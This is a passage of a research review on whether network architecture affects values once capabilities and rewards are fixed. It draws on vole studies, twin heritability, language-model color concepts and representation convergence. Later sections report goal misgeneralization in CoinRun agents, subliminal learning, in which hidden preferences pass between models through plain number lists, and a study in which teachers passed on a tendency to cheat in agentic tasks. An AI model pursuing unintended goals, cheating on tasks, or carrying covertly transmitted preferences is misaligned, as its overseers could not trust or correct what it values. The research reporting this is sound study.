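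Researchers don't yet know why a drug that blocks the receptor prevents bonding when a lifelong absence of the receptor doesn't. An animal that never had the receptor may develop another way to bond, perhaps using vasopressin, while an adult that suddenly loses the use of it has no time to adjust. The drugs may also affect other receptors.

The result shows that bonding doesn't require this one receptor. Other parts of the reward system also contribute. According to *BAC-Based Sequencing of Behaviorally-Relevant Genes in the Prairie Vole*, one type of dopamine receptor is essential for bonding in males, while another seems to inhibit it. *Corticotropin-releasing factor and GABA in the ventral tegmental area modulate partner preference* (Gossman, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the midbrain region that produces much of the brain's dopamine. When researchers inhibited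 either of two types of neuron there during a brief courtship, male prairie voles formed a preference for the female. The case for reward circuits in general is therefore stronger than for the oxytocin receptor.

The voles without the receptor also provide some evidence for screening off. Their brains lacked a component that had seemed essential, yet they still came to prefer their partners. As in the rewired mice, the change affected how soon the preference formed more than whether it formed. Their friendliness to strangers is harder to explain as a delay, because rejecting strangers is part of what makes a bond exclusive.

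### Are human values inherited?

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a broader genetic argument against shard theory. He pointed out that nearly every human trait that researchers can measure reliably, including values, is partly heritable. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits, most of them behavioral, and found an average heritability of 49%. Miller put the heritability of political values and of the main personality traits at about 40%, and cited evidence that genes also influence religious belief, moral intuitions and tastes in food. Siblings' shared environment often had little effect. Miller considered these findings very hard to reconcile with a theory in which people inherit a few crude reward circuits and learn everything else.

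Miller also argued that the theory gets the timing of genetic influence wrong. If genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience then takes over, heritability should fall as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Intelligence is a capability rather than a value, so this example supports his argument less than it seems to, but he also cited a study in which the heritability of helpful behavior rose between the ages of two and seven.

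Turner replied that Miller had misread the assumption about random wiring. It concerns the fine connections of the cortex and allows reward circuits to differ between people and change over a lifetime. Genes could make these circuits differ between the sexes or become active at puberty. Turner doubts that genes can build a circuit that responds only when a person thinks about death, because the idea of death is learned and probably ends up in a different place in each brain. But he accepts that evolution can favor brains that tend to grow up fearing death or caring most about their own group.

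Miller answered that nobody can trace how genes build a hand either, and that failing to imagine how they could encode a fear isn't evidence that they don't. That is a fair reply to Turner's argument, but it doesn't support Miller's own, because showing that a value is heritable doesn't show how genes influence it. For example, some adults inherit the ability to digest milk and others get a stomachache from it, so a liking for milk could be heritable even if no gene affects how much people like the taste. Similarly, people who inherit a stronger response to threats might become more likely to support strict policing, even though their genes contain no information about the police.

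Byrnes, whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, gives innate drives a larger role than Miller's criticism would suggest. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts out with almost no useful content. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely from the genes and contains the drives that determine what is rewarding. In his 2025 work, Byrnes pays particular attention to social drives, including one that makes other people's approval rewarding. A child with a strong drive for approval could become devoted to whatever the people around her admire.

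Byrnes also offers an explanation for why shared upbringing often has so little lasting effect. Parents can reward a child for practicing the piano, but after she leaves home, her own drives continue to reward some activities and not others. If she never enjoyed playing, she will probably stop. Heritability could therefore stay high, or even rise, when people learn their values from experience.

These replies protect shard theory better than they protect the screening-off claim. Some defenders add that genes can adjust the settings of the learning process, such as how quickly a person learns from a bad outcome or how noisy the brain's signals are. This is consistent with shard theory, since a person would still learn values through reinforcement. But if these settings change how people generalize from the same events, they are inductive biases, which are unimportant according to Randall's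 claim. Twin studies of values rarely measure abilities, rewards and learning settings together, so we can't tell from their heritability figures how often this happens.

### What is left once rewards are fixed

Reward circuits are part of the brain's architecture, so holding them fixed narrows Randall's claim. The narrower claim is that the brain's other features, including the inductive biases that Pope considers weak, make little difference to values, and evidence could still contradict it.

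How informative this claim is depends on the number of reward signals. If the brain has a few dozen, such as sweetness, pain and approval, a researcher could in principle list them and compare people who match on them. If evolution has supplied hundreds of narrow ones, perhaps including a liking for particular body shapes that blind and sighted men both inherit, then matching two agents on all of them would already make their values similar. The claim would then be true but leave little of interest to explain. Miller's view of human nature suggests the longer list, while shard theory began with the shorter one.

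Researchers also need to measure the signals before the values form. A scan of an adult who loves music shows a strong response in the accumbens, but twenty years of listening have shaped that response, so using it to explain why she loves music would be partly circular. A better study would follow pairs of twins from infancy and record how their bodies respond to unfamiliar melodies, how well they distinguish notes, and how much music they hear. Years later, researchers could measure how much time or money each twin gives up for music. If genes still strongly predicted those choices among children who had matched on all the early measurements, and better measurement didn't remove the effect, the careful version of the claim would be doubtful too.

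## What language models learn about the senses from text alone

A language model trained only on text has never seen, heard or touched anything, and it has an artificial network instead of a brain. It differs from a sighted person in both capability and architecture, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Comparing the model with a blind person is more useful, because both have to learn about color from language but their architectures differ. If capabilities screen off architecture from concepts, the model and the blind person should have similar ideas about color, and should differ from sighted people in similar ways.

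### Guessing how many colors things have

Hauptman and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 by asking how many colors each of 60 artifacts was likely to have. The artifacts formed 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colors helped one artifact serve its purpose but was irrelevant or distracting in the other. For example, a fairy-tale book needs bright pictures to hold a child's attention, but an instruction manual doesn't. People can identify the flavors of fruit candies by their colors, while painkillers have no flavors to tell apart.

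Nineteen adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults took part. The researchers used 40 of the sighted adults as a reference group and compared everyone else with that group's average. They also put the questions to a version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Because some people give higher numbers than others, the researchers measured each person's estimates relative to that person's own average. They then used Spearman's rho, as in the animal-sorting study, to check whether two sets of estimates ranked the artifacts in the same order.

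On average, a sighted participant's estimates correlated at 0.72 with the reference group's, and a blind participant's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colors to artifacts that benefit from color, and the size of this effect did not reliably differ among them. A separate group had rated how much color helps each artifact serve its purpose, and these ratings predicted the blind group's estimates (0.82) about as well as the sighted group's (0.84).

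Two groups could agree this well just by knowing which artifacts are the colorful ones. For a finer test, Hauptman and colleagues subtracted the estimate for the plainer artifact in each pair from the estimate for its partner. Someone who gives a fairy-tale book nine colors and a manual three has a difference of six for that pair. The researchers then checked whether the groups had large and small differences for the same pairs:

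| Groups compared | Correlation of differences within pairs |
|---|---|
| Two sighted groups | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.23 |

The last correlation is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 resembled the people who had also learned about color from language more than it resembled people who could see, as the screening-off claim predicts for concepts. But with only 30 pairs, the true correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. The evidence for the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 is somewhat stronger, though it comes from only one model and one set of artifacts. By a standard test for two correlations that share a variable, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

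Similar answers also don't show similar reasoning. Blind participants often explained their estimates by an artifact's purpose, while sighted participants mentioned books they owned. GPT-4 mentioned purposes too, but it justified its estimate for the manual by referring to "most I've seen," so its explanations don't reliably show how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues point out that a model with so much text and such a large memory may not need to infer what a blind person has to work out. GPT-4 also made at least one very odd estimate, putting tape for scrapbooking almost five standard deviations above its own average. Blind people put it half a standard deviation above theirs, and sighted people slightly more than half a standard deviation below theirs.

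It is also uncertain whether this model learned only from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe it that way, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counts GPT-4 among the OpenAI and Google models trained on images as well. The version in the color study accepted only text from users, but it could still have been trained on images. If it was, it is harder to explain why it agreed more with blind people than with sighted people.

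### Color in the patterns of words

Researchers already knew that text contains information about how colors look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and two similar models, all small by current standards. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and words that the model treats alike get similar lists. The researchers compared these lists with a map of color in which the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look. They placed words on the map using the names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 color samples.

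For the 18 most common color words, pairs close together on the map tended to be close in the models too. In both, violet was near purple and lavender and far from olive. The match was loose, with a rank correlation of at most 0.33, where 1 is perfect, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. It came mainly from broad groups of similar colors, since the models did not consistently order the colors within a group correctly. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and even simple counts of which words occur near each other recovered part of the map.

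Current models do far better on the colors of particular things. Hauptman and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gives pink for axolotls and brown for aardvarks. They also cite Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in which smaller models sometimes named an unusual color, such as green for bananas, because people mention it more often. Ostarek and colleagues thought subtitles would encourage this mistake in blind people. Blind people don't seem to make it, but only half of those in the earlier study called bananas yellow. A large model does better than they do on such isolated facts, probably because it has processed more text and retains more of it. "Learning about color from language" therefore covers two rather different capabilities, and a mismatch between GPT-4 and blind people wouldn't necessarily come from their different architectures.

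### What text leaves out

Color may be an unusually easy case because people talk about it so much. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of features using about 4,400 words, such as "flower," that thousands of people had rated in earlier studies. Some ratings concerned general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Others concerned how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands and the mouth. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept replying to the questions about the senses and the body that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The models' answers were therefore about others' experience, like those of the blind participants who rated the role of vision for people in general.

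For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no such shortfall:

| Model | Training, according to Xu and colleagues | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
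| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. Movement may be hardest because people seldom need to describe it, for example by explaining which muscles they use to pick a flower. A learner may also have to move to understand movement. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-4 and Gemini did better than their text-only predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, especially on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images caused the improvement, and that its benefits spread to related features such as touch.

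That is plausible, but the newer models may also have had more text or better training, and the companies have not published enough to rule this out. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performs about as well as GPT-4. If text alone can do that, images may not be the main reason for GPT-4's advantage. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask where the boundary between linguistic and sensory knowledge lies, which is hard to say if language already carries a lot of sensory information.

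In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) improved such ratings without adding a sense. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. They then tested whether the model and people treated the same words as similar in sensory and motor features. The correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training instead on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised the English correlation to 0.58 and even improved the model's match to people on movement.

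Before this training, the model's ratings of how much people experience each thing by sight were unrelated to human ratings (−0.08), although GPT-4o-mini can take images as input. A low score may therefore reflect poor skill at this kind of rating more than the lack of a sense. The improvement doesn't prove that senses are unnecessary, since the ratings came from people who had them, and the model became better at summarizing those people's experience.

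A gap also remains in more recent models when they aren't asked about the senses directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the first properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers by whether these concerned the senses and movement, feelings or social life, or were just associated words. The models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. But when the researchers asked for ratings on 14 features, including color, touch and emotion, the best model's correlation with people reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people.

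Lack of sight can't fully explain this, because the models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which all accept images. Larger models gave better ratings but did not list more humanlike properties. The models seem to encode how an abstract idea relates to feelings without using that information when listing the idea's properties, much as some blind people knew that bananas are yellow but did not use color when they judged how similar fruits were. If shard theory is right, this could affect values as well as concepts, because reinforcement strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward and so can't attach a value to something the learner knows but never thinks of.

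### Do capable models end up with the same picture of the world?

Chlapanis and colleagues found that the models' answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. Some researchers expect such agreement to grow, even among models that learn from different kinds of input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On their view, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow, and a good enough learner could infer the same world from either.

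Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a network that does one. Larger networks are better at finding the best of these ways. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. None of this depends much on the type of network, so the hypothesis is close to a claim that capability screens off architecture from representations.

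They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose a learner places two observations close together when they occur together more often than chance would predict, using

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If lightning and storm clouds occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is the logarithm of 10. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one description. Pictures of lightning and storm clouds will then occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a learner that sees only pictures will compute the same similarities as one that reads only descriptions.

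Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text don't carry exactly the same information. One photograph can have many captions, a description can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't state a belief in free speech. But they found some evidence that the two can still lead to similar representations of color. Counting which colors occur near each other in photographs produced roughly the same map of color as learning from text, and both maps resembled human perception.

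### Counting shared neighbors

To test the hypothesis more widely, Huh and colleagues needed to compare an image model with a language model, though the two represent their inputs as lists of numbers with different lengths and meanings. They gave the image model pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language model the captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the *k* other pairs that each model placed closest to it and calculated the share that the two models had in common. The score is the average of these shares over all pairs.

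Suppose *k* is 2 and one of the pictures shows a lemon. The image model places a lime and a tennis ball closest to it, while the language model places the captions for the lime and an orange closest to the lemon's caption. The models share one neighbor out of two, so the lemon scores 0.5. If the other three items score 1, 0.5 and 0, the overall score is the average of all four, which is 0.5. Two models whose neighbors always match score 1.

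Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with image models, and that better image models shared more neighbors with language models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best-matched pair shared, on average, fewer than two of ten neighbors (*k* = 10). Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023, with 1,024 items), so the models clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates a strong resemblance with some noise or a weak resemblance.

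### Retesting the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can distort other measures that had also seemed to support convergence. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which can make unrelated representations look similar on measures that compare all the items at once. They also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers create more opportunities for a close match by chance.

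Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeating the comparison many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures. They counted as similarity only the part of a score above what shuffling usually produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbors. The distances to those neighbors did not match across models, so Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker hypothesis that models converge only on which things are near which.

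Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even this. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, both models may match a car to the same neighbor simply because there is only one other car. With millions of pictures, the image model may match it to a car in the same pose, and the language model may match its caption to one for the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score, which is the average fraction of the ten nearest neighbors that two models share, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is less than one neighbor in a hundred, though still far above chance. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

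When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbors grow with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the items, agreement stayed stable. An image model and a language model therefore agree about broad categories but not about fine distinctions, as BERT did with colors. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models that do better at science, mathematics and logic did not match image models as well as the earlier trend predicted.

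*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues drew the wrong distinction. Counting shared neighbors covers only small neighborhoods and ignores distances, while the measures that failed cover the whole collection and depend on distances, so either difference could explain the results. The researchers therefore used a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They linked all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on this measure generally rose with model size, as it did for shared neighbors, and on both measures it weakened when the researchers also required the distances to match.

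These results are fairly consistent with each other. Image and language models increasingly group the same things together, at least roughly, but the degrees of similarity they assign to those things match much less closely.

Some critics doubt that any such measure could establish what Huh and colleagues claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar patterns don't show what the patterns represent, and suggests looking at how a model uses its representations in a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of input, but considers the appeal to Plato unmotivated because events in the world aren't representations, so representations can't literally converge on them. These objections affect the claim about reality more than the question of architecture, since two networks could arrive at the same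 concepts even if those concepts were inaccurate.

### Shared data or shared capability

The best support here for screening off comes from comparing models that take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed captions of photographs, and checked how each model ranked the similarities between photographs in the same category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. On a similar test across all categories, an image model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. A model's input evidently affects its concepts much more than its family does.

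But families of language models have similar architectures. Nearly all are transformers, and developers train them on much of the same internet text. A harder test would be to train a transformer and another type of network on identical text, then check whether they agree as closely as two transformers do.

Shared data could also explain why image models and language models agree at all. Sighted people wrote the captions, and people chose what to photograph. A language model can learn that lemons resemble limes from the writing of people who have seen both, even if it can't work out anything about appearance for itself. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain the agreement on broad categories. A shared source could also explain why GPT-4 and blind people agree about color, since both learned about it largely from what sighted people say.

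The agreement must depend on capability as well as data, because a network has to be able to extract the pattern, and weaker models agreed less. But developers usually train more capable models on more data, so the trend doesn't show how much capability contributes by itself. A researcher could separate the two by training models of several sizes on the same text, and then models of one size on texts that share little, such as descriptions of two invented worlds. If agreement rose with size in the first experiment and persisted in the second, shared data would be a much less likely explanation.

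These studies all concern concepts, and the closest they come to measuring values is collecting ratings of how good or bad something is. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.93 with people's. This shows that GPT-4 can predict what people like, but not that it would choose the same things.

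## Networks given the same training that come to prefer different things

Researchers can repeat an artificial network's training exactly while changing one part of the learner at a time, which they can't do with people or voles. Networks therefore offer the best chance of finding out whether architecture affects values directly. Several experiments have measured what trained networks choose as well as what they know.

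### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for touching a coin. During training they always put the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that reached the end also reached the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

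The rewards fit both goals equally well, so they could not determine which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which may favor whichever goal is simpler to learn. More varied experience can override such a bias. When coins appeared in random places in 2% of the training levels, agents missed them far less often later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere.

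Even two parts of the same agent learned different goals. One part, the actor, chooses moves, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. Both parts had learned from the same games, but their different jobs may explain why they generalized differently.

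### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently because they had learned to value color more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million games.

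In the original mazes, the program shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built smaller mazes in which both objects stayed visible, and removed the dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat the same training 100 times with different random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, and here it set the network's starting weights and the mazes in which the agent trained.

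Each agent then played 1,000 new mazes containing two objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach one of them, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could check that an agent had kept its skill. The main results, for 100 agents in each group, were as follows:

| Training | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
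| Yellow line, textured background | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, and others the gem |
| Yellow line, black background | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |
| Red line, black background | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way computers store color. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. On a black background, a yellow line appears in the red and green channels, a red line only in the red one, and a green line only in the green one. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and it earns the same reward either way. An agent that uses green will detect a yellow gem but not a red line. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, so its choice between them may depend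 on the line's shape. Given the same choice, an agent that uses red will go to the gem because it can't detect the green line.

This explanation implies that agents that choose green lines over red ones should also choose yellow gems over red lines. They tended to do so, and their preference for green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for gems. But some agents didn't fit this pattern, including one that preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape as well. In a separate group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

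A defender of screening off can reply that many of these agents differ in capability. An agent that ignores the green channel can't see a green line, so it isn't rejecting it, just as a color-blind man isn't rejecting a red berry he can't pick out among the leaves. Its training never tested whether it could detect green things, and some agents lost much of their skill when the line was blue.

The preferences of the agents trained on a red line are harder to explain this way. Against a black background, that line appears only in the red channel, so all of these agents must have learned to use that channel. A yellow line and a red gem both appear in it too, yet some agents pursued the line and about as many pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had not expected this split and could not explain it. It looks more like a difference in what the agents learned to value than in what they could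 detect.

### Where a network's leanings enter

In another set of mazes, agents tended to follow shape rather than color. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then retrained most of them on a different one. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The agents had never had to choose between two goals before, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second.

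Brown and Young also developed a way to predict preferences from an agent's training. Each feature has a salience, which is roughly how quickly the network learns to value it. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, the value it then gives another object x is approximately

value of x = (x · SSᵀg) / |Sᵀg|².

Here g and x are lists of features, S is a table of saliences, and values are scaled so that the goal itself is worth 1. Suppose that shape has a salience of 2 and color a salience of 1, and that learning about one feature doesn't affect any other. After training on a red cross, a black cross is worth 4/5 and a red ring is worth 1/5, so the agent should choose the black cross. In a network with the two saliences reversed, the same training would make the agent choose the red ring.

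Architecture could therefore affect values through the table S without changing what an agent can do. Brown and Young fitted one table to 298 agents that all had the same type of convolutional network, so their results don't show whether the table differs between network types. Comparing these agents with Langosco's color-following agents doesn't show this either, because Langosco's differed in mazes, objects and training as well as in network.

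### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks, the two types in Chan's example, have tested how they recognize images, which concerns concepts more than values. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. The networks had trained on the same collections of images, but the transformers classified these pictures by shape more often than the convolutional network did. Further training on blurred, recolored and otherwise altered pictures made both types rely more on shape.

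In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) consider such pictures an unfair test, partly because the texture fills the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They removed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail.

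| | Accuracy kept without local shape | Accuracy kept with less texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional), basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | 64% | 92% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with text | 76% | 95% |

Better training brought ResNet50 close to an ordinary transformer without changing the type of network. Earlier researchers may therefore have credited architecture with differences that came from training. But EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks remained very sensitive to shuffling, and Burgert and colleagues think their architecture or limited capacity may be partly responsible. How transformers are trained seems to matter less for one basic use of shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026)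 found that most recent transformers use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds, whether they learned from labels, from images alone or from images with text.

A network's starting weights can matter as much as its type. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues trained 430 models of four types, including transformers and convolutional networks. Some started from random weights, and others from weights the researchers had prepared by training the network on many similar tasks. In one test, a network was given five labeled pictures and had to infer the rule behind the labels, such as "red and small." The four types' average accuracies ranged from 64% to 72% with random starting weights and from 82% to 86% with prepared weights.

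Suitable starting weights can make very different networks learn alike, at least on familiar kinds of problems. On an arithmetic task, large differences between types of network remained even with these weights, and every type failed on problems far from those it had practiced. These tests measured learning ability and gave the networks no chance to show a preference.

### A preference passed on through numbers

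Starting weights have a clearer effect on preferences in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982." They remove any answers that refer to cats and train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest, which contain only numbers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it between models that started from different weights.

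They also gave a mathematical explanation, which a simplified version of the argument makes clearer. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student has the teacher's original weights, their outputs on any input differ by about JΔ. One small training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and Δ is

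Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on anything, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights toward the teacher's. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so making its numbers more like the teacher's need not make it any fonder of cats.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models for the shared change. Telling a teacher model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and training a student on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed that shift from a teacher while it was writing its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. The shift affects what a model writes about animals, but it also incidentally affects the numbers it writes,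 in ways that differ from model to model. For example, applying a trait's shift to a model called OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written under the same trait.

### Which part of "the same model" matters?

Two copies of a model share the same starting weights and the same training text, in the same order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these features separately, mainly in Pythia, a family of small language models built for research. Some published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained new versions.

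They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favorite animal, and compared it with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students beat every control, and how much more likely those students were than their matched controls to name the animal:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase for those students |
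|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row shows far more successes than chance would produce, so a student can acquire the preference without sharing its teacher's starting weights. But the effect is usually much weaker when the starting weights differ. Among Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, different starting weights reduced the median increase from 35 points to 2. Among OLMo models trained on the same collection of text, the median increase fell from about 10 points to 3.

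This is a strong counterexample to screening off. The students receive equivalent training and have similar abilities, but whether they acquire the preference depends heavily on their starting weights. Knowing those starting weights would make their preferences much easier to predict, even for someone who already knew their abilities and training data.

The successful student picks up a preference from numbers that don't convey it to other models. A defender could call this an extra capability, and Tang and colleagues did find that models differ in how well they pass on preferences and how well they pick them up. But the only evidence for this capability is the preference itself, so counting it would make the claim true by definition.

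A more serious problem is that the student never receives a reward. It learns by imitation, while shard theory explains values through reinforcement, so the result counts more against screening off in general than against Randall's version. Naming a favorite animal also barely counts as a value. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct, since its teachers passed on a tendency to cheat in an agentic task. They also passed on skills, including better letter counting, so researchers can't assume that a student's abilities stay the same.

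The training method may matter too. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only when they trained a small add-on to the model and left its original weights unchanged, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced it without either condition, so neither seems essential.

Starting weights seem to matter most when the training data give only weak evidence of the preference. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Preferences passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. The probabilities included those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing these names from the training sharply reduced the effect. Similarly, a few informative levels in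 CoinRun were enough to overcome the agents' bias toward the end of the level.

A preference can also spread to related things. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found that a teacher model that preferred one color could make student models prefer similar colors.

### Do capable models want the same things?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, even though companies train them separately, from different starting weights. The researchers presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B." They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favor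 whichever comes first.

They then estimated a utility for each event, meaning a number that represents how much the model values it. Since answers vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

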